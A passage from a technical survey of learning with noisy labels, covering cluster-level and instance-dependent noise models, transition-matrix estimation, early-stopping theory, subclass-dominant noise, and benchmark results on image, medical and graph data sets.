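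In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared flipped labels with missing data on five tabular and two medical image data sets. They removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of its positive labels to negative, and tested on unaltered data. Wrong labels led to discrimination more readily than missing data did, especially when other features could be used to predict group membership. The cluster weights may explain the difference. Leaving a group out gives its mistakes a weight of zero, but flipping more than half of its positive labels gives its false negatives a negative weight, so training rewards them.

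### A transition matrix for each cluster

With many classes, each cluster needs its own transition matrix. *Extended T* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses such matrices to approximate noise that depends on the individual input, assuming that similar inputs tend to have similar labelling errors. It divides the training data into clusters that each contain anchor points for every class, and estimates a matrix for each cluster. It also adds a row for examples that belong to none of the classes. For RVL-CDIP, which has 16 categories and many pages that fit none of them, the matrix would have 17 rows and 16 columns.

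Using a single noise matrix for all the data can leave the whole bias in place. Suppose the classes are equally common within A and within B, and A has 25% noise. Both classes then have a flip rate of 20% over the whole population, and backward correction with these rates gives estimated risks of 0.15 for h1 and 0.117 for h2. These are the risks in a population where A and B have shares of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of their true shares, so the correction still picks h2. Separate matrices for A and B fix this. Using more clusters fits the noise better but leaves fewer examples for estimating each matrix, and if the flip rate varies inside a cluster, its matrix is only an average.

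Finding anchor points in every cluster is difficult. In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) instead assume that an example and its two nearest neighbours, measured on features from a neural network, have the same true class, which need not be known. The three observed labels can then be treated as independent observations of that class.

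With two classes, this is enough to solve for the flip rates. Take ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.4 with equally common classes, as in the example of class-conditional noise. An example has the label +1 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. An example and its nearest neighbour both have it with probability 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.58, and all three with probability 0.5 × 1³ + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.532. Anyone can estimate these three numbers from the noisy data. Let a = 1 − ρ₊ and b = ρ₋ be the chances that a positive and a negative get the label +1. Then

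a + b = (0.532 − 0.7 × 0.58) / (0.58 − 0.7²) = 0.126 / 0.09 = 1.4,

ab = 1.4 × 0.7 − 0.58 = 0.40.

The two numbers with this sum and product are 1 and 0.4. Since ρ₊ + ρ₋ is less than 1, a must be the larger, which recovers ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.4. Zhu and colleagues prove that agreement among three neighbours is also enough when there are more classes. The method uses far more examples than the anchor approach, and it can run on a subset of the data to estimate a local matrix.

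The method depends on neighbours' labels flipping independently given their true class. Suppose that neighbours always share their mistakes, and that each neighbourhood has a 10% chance of being mislabelled as a whole. All three probabilities are then 0.5, and the same equations give a = 1 and b = 0, so the estimated noise is zero.

### One mistake for a whole cluster

Mistakes shared across a cluster, as when a clerk misreads the instructions for a whole batch, leave the expected share of wrong labels unchanged but raise its variance. If 10,000 labels flip independently with probability 10%, the share of wrong labels has a standard deviation of 0.003. If the examples form 100 equal clusters that each flip as a whole with the same probability, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, so the 10,000 labels estimate the noise rate only as precisely as 100 independent ones would.

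Examples in the same cluster often share only some of their label mistakes. If each cluster has m examples and the flips of any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the fraction of flipped labels is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as with independent flips. A correlation of just 0.05 in clusters of 100 gives a factor of 5.95, so 10,000 labels give about the same variance as 1,700 labels with independent flips.

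Flipping labels in clusters affects the choice between classifiers most when the classifiers differ consistently on the inputs within each cluster. With 10,000 examples and independent flips at 10%, ERM picks h2 about 0.05% of the time. If the labels instead flip in whole batches of 100, each a random mix of A and B, ERM picks h2 about 0.08% of the time. In an average batch h1 makes 11 mistakes and h2 makes 13, so reversing every label changes the difference between them by only 4. If 80 of the batches come entirely from A and 20 entirely from B, reversing a batch changes the difference by an average of 20 mistakes for A and 60 for B, and ERM picks h2 about 6% of the time.

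For a rich hypothesis class, the harm is worse and more lasting. If all the examples with one page layout have the same wrong label, the data contain no correct label for that layout, and a classifier flexible enough to treat each layout separately learns the wrong label. If a tenth of the clusters are mislabelled, its clean risk stays at about 10%, however many more examples it sees from the same clusters. Under independent flips at the same rate, the majority label in each cluster would almost certainly be right.

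*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compares scattered and concentrated noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. Concentrated noise corrupts labels in clusters of similar images. Networks trained with either kind had about the same test accuracy up to 15% noise, but the gap widened at higher rates.

| Wrong labels | Uniform noise | Locally concentrated noise |
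|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 90% | 85% |
| 35% | 89% | 83% |
| 45% | 88% | 70% |
| 55% | 87% | 68% |

At 35% noise, accuracy under concentrated noise was 83% with 70% of the training data and still 83% with all of it.

### Early stopping on clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove for clustered data that a network learns the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones. The inputs form K clusters of roughly equal size. Each input lies within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class. The class labels are numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by at least δ. In a cluster of n_g examples, at most ρ n_g labels may be wrong, and these errors can be chosen arbitrarily.

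The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared error from random starting weights. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the clusters are tight enough and

ρ ≤ δ/8,

then after a number of steps that does not depend on the sample size, the network very probably gives the true class for every input within ε₀ of a centre. This includes the mislabelled training examples. With labels of +1 and −1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong.

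When training adjusts the weights to fit one example, the predictions for its whole cluster of nearly identical inputs shift in the same direction. In a cluster of 100 positives with 25 wrong labels, the average label is 0.5, and the network quickly learns to output about 0.5, which is closer to +1 than to −1. To fit the 25 wrong labels as well, it has to turn tiny differences between inputs into large differences in output. Li and colleagues prove that this requires moving the weights by a distance proportional to δ/ε₀, far more than the clean labels require, and so takes many more steps.

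The limit of a quarter probably comes from the proof rather than the method, since the average label in a cluster stays on the correct side of zero until half of the labels are wrong. The condition also becomes strict with many classes, because the theorem represents each class as a number between −1 and 1. Ten evenly spaced classes have δ = 2/9, which allows fewer than 3% wrong labels per cluster.

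Experiments show the same pattern outside these assumptions. Li and colleagues gave random labels to half of the handwritten digits in the MNIST training set. With early stopping, the network's predictions for the training images matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* also found the two stages of its theorem on CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first fell, then rose until it had fitted all of them.

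The theorem limits the share of wrong labels in each cluster. It can hold when 25% of all labels are wrong if they are spread evenly across the clusters, but it does not cover a data set with 2% wrong labels if they fill one cluster. The network first learns the average label in each cluster, and in that cluster the average is wrong.

### Subclass-dominant noise

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, show that this happens in practice. They call noise subclass-dominant if the most common label in some subclass is wrong. For example, Sphynx cats have no whiskers, so an inexperienced annotator may label most of them as dogs. To test the effect, they divided the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 into landed and flying ones and labelled all the landed ones "automobile". This made only 2.7% of the labels in the data set wrong, but the network memorised the wrong labels early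 in training, so early stopping could not separate them from the correct ones.

For a larger test they used CIFAR-100, which groups 100 kinds of object into 20 classes of five. In each class they relabeled images of one kind as the next class, so that whales, for example, were labeled as fish. At a noise rate of 20%, every image of that kind has the wrong label. The table compares this with other types of noise at the same rate. The first column of results gives the best test accuracy at any point in training. The second gives the accuracy after they retrained only the network's last layer on clean labels.

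| Noise (20% of labels) | Best test accuracy | Last layer retrained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Uniform | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Instance-dependent | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Flips to the next class | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Subclass-dominant | 68.5% | 81.7% |

Subclass-dominant noise produces the worst classifier but the best features. The classifier's 68.5% accuracy is almost exactly what a network would score if it matched one trained on clean labels on four subclasses out of five and was always wrong on the fifth (0.8 × 85.2% = 68.2%). The network has learned to recognise whales well but gives them the wrong label.

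Bai and colleagues use the good features to correct the labels. Their method, NoiseCluster, trains well past the usual early stopping point, groups the examples of each observed class by their features, and treats the largest group as correctly labelled. It then gives every other group the label of the examples nearest to it. With 12% noise, where 60% of each affected subclass is mislabelled, it reached 80.2% accuracy, against 70.4% for ordinary training. With 20% noise, it reached 72.7%, against 65.2%. On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, it reached 75.5%, against 69.2% for ordinary training and 74.8% for the best earlier method they tested.

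The repair relies on mislabelled examples looking different from the class they were assigned to, and Bai and colleagues say it could struggle when the two look alike. Pre-training the network without labels did not help, because it then learned both the right and the wrong labels faster. Audits have a similar weakness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that its method for finding label errors without trusted labels worked when the errors affected part of a group, but less well when they affected nearly all of it.

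### Labels from a weaker model

Labels now commonly come from another model, often a smaller or older one. Its mistakes are concentrated in the region it cannot handle. They recur across similar inputs, because the model gives those inputs similar answers, and querying it again repeats them. If the weak model does no better than chance in cluster B, which contains 20% of the inputs, the weight of B in the noisy risk is 0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0. Two classifiers that agree on cluster A then have the same noisy risk, even if one is always right in B and the other is always wrong.

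Even so, a stronger model trained on such labels sometimes outperforms the model that produced them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and some study it as a model of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, attribute it to the kinds of example in the data. They assume that an input may contain an easy pattern that both models can use, a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, or both. The weak model has a low error rate ε₁ on inputs with the easy pattern and a much higher rate ε₂ on inputs with only the hard one.

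The strong model learns the hard pattern almost entirely from the overlapping examples, which contain both patterns, because the labels on the hard-only examples are too noisy. The weak model labels the overlapping examples well by using the easy pattern, and the strong model can learn that the hard pattern predicts the same labels. It can then apply the hard pattern to the hard-only examples. The useful sample size for learning the hard pattern is therefore the number of overlapping examples, not the size of the data set.

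In their experiments on artificial data, a strong model struggled to learn the hard pattern when very few examples overlapped, and sometimes did worse on easy inputs too. As the share of overlapping examples grew, its accuracy rose sharply and approached that of a strong model trained on true labels. Adding overlapping examples made little difference to the weak model.

Overlapping examples are not labelled as such in real data, so Shin and colleagues estimate which ones they are. They first set aside the examples on which the weak model has low confidence, since these are probably hard-only. Among the rest, they look for examples whose features align most closely with those of the hard-only group. When several sources of unlabelled data are available, their selection algorithm tries each one and then draws more from those that seem to contain the most overlap. The estimate relies on the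 weak model being less confident where it is wrong. If the model is confidently wrong about a whole region, as the network was about the whales, its confidence cannot be used to find that region.

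## Instance-dependent noise

A radiologist is more likely to misread a blurred X-ray than a sharp one, even when the patients have the same disease and the images come from the same hospital. A single flip rate for a class or cluster averages over such differences. Under instance-dependent noise, each input has its own flip rate, which is usually unknown.

### Versions of the model

In the simplest version, the flip rate is a function ρ(x) of the input alone, so at a given input both classes have the same chance of a wrong label. The more general version has two functions, ρ₊(x) for examples whose true class is +1 and ρ₋(x) for the others. Menon and colleagues require ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every input, the same condition placed on the two rates of class-conditional noise.

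Where the classes overlap, it matters whether the flip rate depends on the true label as well as on the instance. Suppose that a kind of faint shadow on an X-ray is a tumour 40% of the time. If doctors mislabel 30% of these shadows whatever their cause, they label 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of them "tumour", so "harmless" is still the more common label. If doctors never miss a tumour but label 30% of the harmless shadows as tumours, the share rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%. The second kind of noise changes the more probable label, even though no flip rate exceeds 30% in either case.

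Theorists also study Massart noise, where every input has ρ(x) ≤ ρ_max < 1/2 and the rates can otherwise vary freely. It is named after a condition that Massart and Nédélec introduced for overlapping classes. When each input has one correct label, the probability of observing that label exceeds the probability of observing the wrong one by 1 − 2ρ(x), which is at least h = 1 − 2ρ_max. This makes learning faster. If the class of classifiers contains the best one, the excess risk on noisy labels shrinks like V/(nh), where V is the VC dimension, instead of 1/√n. The excess risk on clean labels can be up to 1/h times larger, which gives V/(nh²). For ρ_max = 0.4, 1/h² is 25, the same multiplier as for independent noise at 40%.

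Tsybakov noise has no fixed ceiling. The rates may come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a small part of the population:

P(1/2 − ρ(X) ≤ t) ≤ C t^q for every t ≥ 0,

where C and q are positive constants. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, the share of inputs within t of one half is 2t, so the condition holds with C = 2 and q = 1. One input in ten then has a rate above 45%, and one in a hundred has a rate above 49.5%. A larger q allows fewer such inputs. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, apply the same formula to the clean class probability, with |η(X) − 1/2| in place of 1/2 − ρ(X). It then limits how many cases are ambiguous to begin with, and says nothing about the noise.

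Boundary-consistent noise is a model of human error in which the flip rate is highest where η(x) is near one half and falls as the input becomes a clearer case of either class. Menon and colleagues let each class have its own rate function, provided that the difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ never increases as the input becomes more likely to be positive.

| Version | Condition on the rates | Bayes classifier unchanged? | Inputs keep their order by η(x)? |
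|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | ρ(x) < 1/2, same for both classes | Yes | Not always |
| Input and class | ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 | Not always | Not always |
| Massart | ρ(x) ≤ ρ_max < 1/2 | Yes | Not always |
| Tsybakov | Few inputs with ρ(x) near 1/2 | Yes | Not always |
| Boundary-consistent | Highest near η(x) = 1/2 | Yes, if both classes have the same rate | Yes |

### Noise that depends on the input alone

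When both classes have the rate ρ(x), the probability of an observed +1 is

η̃(x) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − 1/2).

The noise moves every class probability towards one half, scaling its difference from one half by a factor that depends on the input. This factor is positive when ρ(x) is below one half, so the more probable label stays the same at every input. The Bayes classifier is therefore the same for noisy and clean labels.

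Menon and colleagues reach this conclusion through a relation between the two risks, which also covers other losses. At an input x, the expected 0-1 loss against the observed label is ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))e, where e is 1 if h is wrong and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it by w(x) = 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)) leaves e plus a term that does not depend on h. Averaged over the inputs, this gives

E[w(X) · 1{h(X) ≠ Ỹ}] = R(h) + E[ρ(X)/(1 − 2ρ(X))].

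The clean risk is thus a reweighted noisy risk, apart from a constant. The same holds for any symmetric loss. If a classifier can choose its prediction for each input separately, multiplying the loss at an input by a positive number does not change the best prediction there, so the weighted and unweighted risks have the same minimiser.

The weights also limit the damage when a classifier is merely close to the best. If every rate is at most ρ_max, then

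excess clean risk ≤ excess noisy risk / (1 − 2ρ_max).

With a maximum flip probability of ρ_max = 0.4, a classifier within 0.01 of the lowest noisy risk is within 0.05 of the lowest clean risk. Any method whose risk on noisy labels converges to the Bayes risk therefore also converges to the Bayes risk on clean labels. This includes training a rich class of models with an ordinary convex loss such as the logistic loss.

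The guarantee is specific to the threshold of one half. Suppose a screening programme wants to flag everyone whose probability of disease exceeds t. From the formula for η̃,

η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t),

and the term with ρ(x) vanishes only for t = 1/2. Take t = 0.1. A patient with a 20% chance of disease and error-free labels has η̃ = 0.20. Another, with a 5% chance and a flip rate of 30%, has η̃ = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.32. The programme should flag only the first patient, but any single cut-off on the noisy probability that flags this patient also flags the healthier one. Measures such as the F-score and the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the two classes, generally use thresholds other than one half, so they have the same problem.

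Boundary-consistent noise avoids this reversal because it puts less noise on clearer cases. If the 5% patient had a flip rate of 10% and the 20% patient one of 30%, the noisy probabilities would be 0.14 and 0.38, in the right order. Menon and colleagues prove that this noise always preserves the order. A method that ranks inputs well on noisy labels, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative), therefore also ranks them well on clean ones. They also show that when η(x) is an unknown increasing function of a linear score, the noisy probability has the same form. The existing Isotron algorithm, which learns the score and the increasing function together, can then fit it efficiently without knowing the flip rates.

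### Equal rates in every cluster and the wrong winner

Menon and colleagues assume a rich class and warn that the result may fail for a restricted one. The running example shows how badly it can fail when the labels flip at the following rates.

| Inputs | Share of the population | Flip rate | How much a mistake counts, 1 − 2ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only h1 is wrong | 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
| Only h2 is wrong | 0.13 | 40% | 0.2 |
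| Both are right, cluster A | 0.64 | 17.5% | 0.65 |
| Both are right, cluster B | 0.12 | 30% | 0.4 |

In cluster A the average rate is 0.15 × 40% + 0.80 × 17.5% = 20%, and in B it is 0.05 × 40% + 0.60 × 30% = 20%. An audit of each cluster would find the same error rate as under independent noise at 20%, which leaves h1 ahead. But the noisy risks are

R̃(h1) = 0.20 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.31,

R̃(h2) = 0.20 + 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.226.

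ERM now selects h2, which has a much lower noisy risk. All the noise rates are below one half, so a perfect classifier would have the lowest possible noisy risk, 0.20, and ERM would select it if the class were rich enough to contain it.

Correcting for the cluster rates does not help. Both clusters have the same rate, so the correction only subtracts 0.20 and divides by 0.6, which gives estimated risks of 0.183 for h1 and 0.043 for h2. The true weights w(x) are 5 where h2 is wrong, 1 where h1 is wrong, and about 1.54 and 2.5 elsewhere. With these weights, the noisy risks are 0.632 for h1 and 0.652 for h2, which equal the clean risks plus a constant of 0.522. However, with 10,000 noisy examples, weighted ERM still picks h2 about 14% of the time, and it needs about 14 times as many examples as ERM on clean data to be equally reliable. It also requires the value of ρ(x) at every input.

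### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues, in *Label Noise*, measure how much a noisy label still reveals at each input, for any number of classes. Let η_j(x) be the clean probability of class j, and η̃_j(x) the probability that the observed label is j. Their relative signal strength is

M(x) = min over j of [max_i η̃_i(x) − η̃_j(x)] / [max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x)],

where 0/0 counts as infinity. The denominator is the lead of the most probable clean class over class j, and the numerator is the lead of the most probable noisy class over j. The minimum picks out the class that the noise has made hardest to rule out.

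In their three-class example, the correct label is certainly class 2, so the clean probabilities are (0, 1, 0), while the noisy ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Class 2 leads class 1 by 1 in the clean probabilities and by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in the noisy ones, a ratio of 0.3. The ratio for class 3 is 0.5, and the signal strength is the smaller of the two, 0.3. If every noisy label at the input were class 3, the noisy probabilities would be (0, 0, 1) and the signal strength would be 0, which means that the noisy and clean Bayes classifiers disagree there.

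General measures of distance between distributions can mislead here. For clean probabilities of (0.05, 0.7, 0.25), the noisy probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) are closer in Kullback–Leibler divergence than (0.25, 0.7, 0.05). But they have a lower signal strength (0.67 versus 0.69), because classification depends only on which class leads and by how much.

With two classes, the signal strength M(x) is the ratio (η̃(x) − 1/2)/(η(x) − 1/2), or 0 if that is negative. When the noise depends on the input alone, the ratio is 1 − 2ρ(x), which is also the weight of a mistake at x in the noisy risk. Under Massart noise, M(x) therefore stays above a fixed positive level everywhere.

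The bounds concern problems in which M(x) is greater than κ on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. With K classes and n examples, the worst-case lower bound on the expected excess risk, given earlier for two classes, becomes

((K − 1)/K) ε + (a constant) × 1/(κ√n).

The noisy labels may carry no signal on the remaining share ε of the inputs, and a method that must guess among K equally plausible classes is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time. On the other inputs, a weak signal slows learning by a factor of 1/κ.

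ERM that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. If the class of classifiers contains the noisy Bayes classifier and has a Natarajan dimension of V (the counterpart of the VC dimension for many classes), its expected excess risk is at most

ε + (a constant and logarithmic factors) × (1/κ)√(V/n).

The proof compares the excess clean and noisy risks of any classifier f at each input x. If f predicts class j at x, its excess risk there is max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x) under clean labels and max_i η̃_i(x) − η̃_j(x) under noisy labels. Where M(x) > κ, the clean excess is at most 1/κ times the noisy excess, and elsewhere it is at most 1. The excess clean risk of f is therefore at most the minimum over κ of the share of inputs with M(x) ≤ κ plus 1/κ times its excess noisy risk. When the noise rates never exceed ρ_max, the signal strength is at least 1 − 2ρ_max at every input, and this reduces to Menon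 and colleagues' bound.

In the running example, the inequality bounds the clean risk of h2 by 0.026/0.2 = 0.13, which is its exact value, but it bounds the clean risk of h1 only by about 0.41, far above the true 0.11. These upper bounds do not determine which classifier is better. The theorem for ERM does not apply, since the pair {h1, h2} does not contain the noisy Bayes classifier.

Whether ERM is nearly optimal also depends on what the learner knows. The lower bound applies to learners that have only noisy examples, and it is a worst-case bound over the problem class. In Patrini and colleagues' test with 60% flips between similar CIFAR-10 classes, forward correction with the exact matrix did far better than training that ignored the noise. The signal strength was zero for the affected classes, but the matrix supplied information that the noisy labels could not. Zhu and colleagues show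 that without such outside knowledge, no method can guarantee much better performance than ERM. They note that Im and Grigas reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

A fixed κ is a crude description if the signal strength falls off gradually. Zhu and colleagues therefore also make an assumption similar to Tsybakov's condition, that the share of inputs with M(x) ≤ κ is at most Cκ^α + ε for every κ. The part of the bound that depends on sample size then shrinks like n^(−α/(2+2α)), for example n^(−1/4) when α = 1, and ε becomes the share of inputs where the noisy and clean Bayes classifiers disagree. ERM can be run without knowing α.

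They also show that ε is zero for every clean distribution only if, at every input, all classes have the same flip rate, the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes and the correct label remains the most common one. The flip rate may differ between inputs. For two classes, this means that the noise depends only on the input and ρ(x) < 1/2, so Menon and colleagues' condition cannot be weakened without an assumption about the clean data. If every input has one correct label, ε is zero as long as that label remains the most common one, as under class-conditional noise.

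The theory alone is not enough for large neural networks, because they can memorise noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by fitting only a linear classifier to the noisy labels, using features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. They compared this method with the leading methods on a public leaderboard in May 2024, using CIFAR-N, a set of CIFAR images that people relabelled.

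| Labels | Linear classifier, noise ignored | ProMix | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 98.7% | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | 95.7% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 73.8% | 71.1% |

The linear classifier did best in every category except the noisiest labels for CIFAR-10. Much of its lead probably comes from the features. In the same experiments, linear classifiers on several kinds of features lost little accuracy as noise increased, but their accuracy without noise varied with the quality of the features. The result still shows that a simple classifier on good features can work well without any noise handling. Zhu and colleagues also used classifiers fitted to clean and to noisy labels to estimate that the region without signal covers at most 4% of the images, even though 40% of those noisiest labels are wrong.

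### Modelling the transition matrix at each input

Instead of ignoring the noise, one can estimate a transition matrix T(x) for every input and use it to correct the loss. However, the noisy data alone cannot determine T(x). With ten classes, they provide nine free numbers at each input (the probabilities of the observed labels), while T(x) has 90 unknowns and the clean probabilities have nine more. Even with two classes, an input whose observed label is +1 70% of the time could be a certain positive with a 30% flip rate, an ambiguous case with no noise, or a certain negative with a 70% flip rate. If all inputs share one matrix, a few anchor points can determine it, but with instance-dependent noise each input has its own unknowns.

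A known upper bound on the noise rates is enough to determine the more probable true label for some inputs. The clean probability η(x) is above one half exactly when η̃(x) is above (1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x))/2, by the same algebra as for class-conditional noise. If neither rate exceeds 0.4, this threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The more probable true label is therefore +1 if η̃(x) is above 0.7 and −1 if it is below 0.3. The other inputs, including the faint shadow with 58% "tumour" labels, remain undecided.

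Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, first extract examples whose more probable true label they can establish in this way. They then train a second network to output T(x), with a penalty whenever two neighbouring inputs with the same observed label get different matrices. They reason that people tend to make the same mistakes on images that look alike. But smoothness alone does not identify the noise. If T(x) is the identity matrix at every input, which means there are no label errors, it is perfectly smooth and fits the noisy data exactly when the clean probabilities are set equal to the noisy ones. Identifying the noise therefore depends mostly on the extracted examples, which come from inputs where the noisy labels were already clear.

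*Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that annotators err because of parts of an image, such as ears or wheels. It represents each image's features as a weighted sum of r parts, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and gives each part its own transition matrix. T(x) is the sum of these matrices with the same weights. If an image has weight 0.7 on a part for which cats are labeled as dogs 40% of the time and weight 0.3 on a part for which this happens 10% of the time, its cat-to-dog rate is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%. Since each anchor point gives one row of its T(x), r anchor points per class are enough to solve for the parts' matrices. The paper reports beating earlier methods by almost 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 50% synthetic noise. The method's weakness is its assumption that the weights that reconstruct an image's features also give its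 transition matrix, which can't be checked from noisy labels.

Additional information can replace some of these assumptions. Berthon and colleagues use confidence scores, which are estimates of how likely each observed label is to be right. Zhu, Zhang and Ren use a small sample in which experts have checked the noisy labels. In their main example, software extracts labels for a huge number of chest X-rays from patients' records, and radiologists can review only a few. They estimate the flip rates from the small sample and η̃(x) from the large one. Together these estimates give the threshold at each input, and the method relabels only examples that clear it by a safety margin. For the others, it either asks experts about the most informative cases or draws provisional labels at random during training. This approach deals with identification directly, but estimating two flip rates that vary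 with x from a small sample is much harder than estimating two constants.

### Same rate, different shape

Oyen and colleagues showed in 2022 that the overall noise rate is a poor predictor of the harm from instance-dependent noise. They compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip in artificial data. One flipped mostly examples near the boundary between classes. Another, the worst case in their theory, flipped the clearest examples of each class to the most plausible wrong class. This lowered accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%, where uniform flips did almost no harm. When every example was equally likely to flip and only the choice of wrong class depended on the input, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those under class-dependent noise.

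Label flips near the boundary do little harm because a wrong decision there adds little risk. Predicting the less probable class at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the risk at x, which is 0.10 when η(x) = 0.55 and 0.98 when η(x) = 0.99. Noise that reverses the decision on the clearer input therefore adds nearly ten times as much risk. Boundary-consistent noise, the natural model of honest human error, is thus among the least harmful kinds.

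They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of noise based on visual similarity. In one, whole classes flipped to similar-looking classes. In the other, the flips depended on how close each image was to other classes. The table gives accuracy on clean labels for MixUp, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | 1 wrong class | 2 wrong classes | 5 wrong classes |
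|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, by class | 77.8% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| 40%, by image | 76.1% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| 60%, by class | 12.3% | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 60%, by image | 41.8% | 53.6% | 60.2% |

Image-dependent noise did more harm than class-dependent noise in most settings. The exception, 60% noise with one wrong class, also fits the theory. At that rate, class-dependent noise makes the wrong label more likely than the correct one for every image, while image-dependent noise probably leaves the correct label more likely for some images.

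### Synthetic generators

Most tests of methods for instance-dependent noise use synthetic label noise, and a common choice is the procedure of Xia and colleagues. It draws a flip rate for each image from a normal distribution centered on the desired overall rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then multiplies the image by a random matrix specific to its true class, which gives a score for every class. It converts the scores of the wrong classes into probabilities for choosing the new label if the original one flips.

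This noise depends on the input less than its name suggests. The program draws the flip rates independently of the images, so a blurred picture is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Only the choice of the wrong class depends on the image, and with two classes there is only one wrong class, so the noise becomes instance-independent. A method can therefore do well on this test without being able to handle data in which hard images are mislabeled more often. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, that the random scores used to choose the wrong class are unrelated to which classes people confuse. They keep the random flip rates but take the wrong labels from the predictions of a network trained on clean images, so that an image's label usually flips to a class the image resembles.

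### Medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods with ordinary training on seven medical data sets. The table shows some of the results for PathMNIST, about 107,000 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with 50% wrong labels. VolMinNet estimates a single transition matrix for all images. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each selects the examples with the smallest loss for the other to train on, assuming that their labels are probably correct. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any point in training, and "end" is the average over the last five passes through the data.

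| Method | Uniform flips: best | End | Instance-dependent flips: best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 52.3% | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| VolMinNet | 93.0% | 56.9% | 77.2% | 54.0% |
| Co-teaching | 92.8% | 82.8% | 91.9% | 86.5% |

Uniform flips at 50% noise spread the errors over eight classes, about 6% each, so the correct label is still by far the most common. The instance-dependent flips tend to go to one similar-looking class, which leaves the correct label almost tied with a wrong one. The single matrix did not help against them. Co-teaching did, but the benchmark gives it the noise rate, which is rarely known in practice. At 90% noise, no method exceeded 30% accuracy even at its best. With nine classes, even uniform flips make each wrong label more common than the correct one once noise exceeds 88.9%.

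Selecting examples by their loss hurt performance on data with rare classes. On DermaMNIST, which has seven kinds of skin lesion and is dominated by one, Co-teaching reached 74.4% at 20% noise, while ordinary training reached 80.6%. Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training, because these examples had higher losses than most mislabelled ones, and it scored zero on both classes.

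### Graphs with labels from a language model

In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a language model's mistakes as label noise. Their data sets are graphs of linked items, such as papers that cite each other or products that people buy together. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each item from its text. They then produced five other kinds of noise at the same overall rate and trained GraphSAGE, a neural network that combines an item's own features with those of its neighbours.

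| Noise | Cora-ML, papers (31% wrong) | History, books (32% wrong) | Photo, products (36% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 83.2% | 73.3% |
| Uniform | 73.6% | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| All errors go to the next class | 66.5% | 78.8% | 66.1% |
| Based on neighbours' labels | 80.2% | 81.7% | 73.6% |
| Based on similarity of features | 77.2% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| Based on a trained model's doubts | 76.7% | 81.5% | 70.0% |
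| Language model | 70.3% | 66.5% | 59.3% |

On the book data, uniform noise lowered accuracy by less than a point and the language model's labels lowered it by almost 17. The language model labelled *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East", for example, when the correct category was "World". If it labels similar books the same way, the wrong label is the most common one for that kind of book, and the signal strength there is zero. Kim and colleagues generated each kind of noise ten times on Cora-ML and found that uniform noise mislabelled different papers each time, while the language model repeatedly mislabelled the same ones. Across the data sets, accuracy was lower when the errors went to a few classes than when they spread evenly. Noise based on a model's uncertainty, which falls mostly on ambiguous items, did much less harm, as the cost argument predicts.

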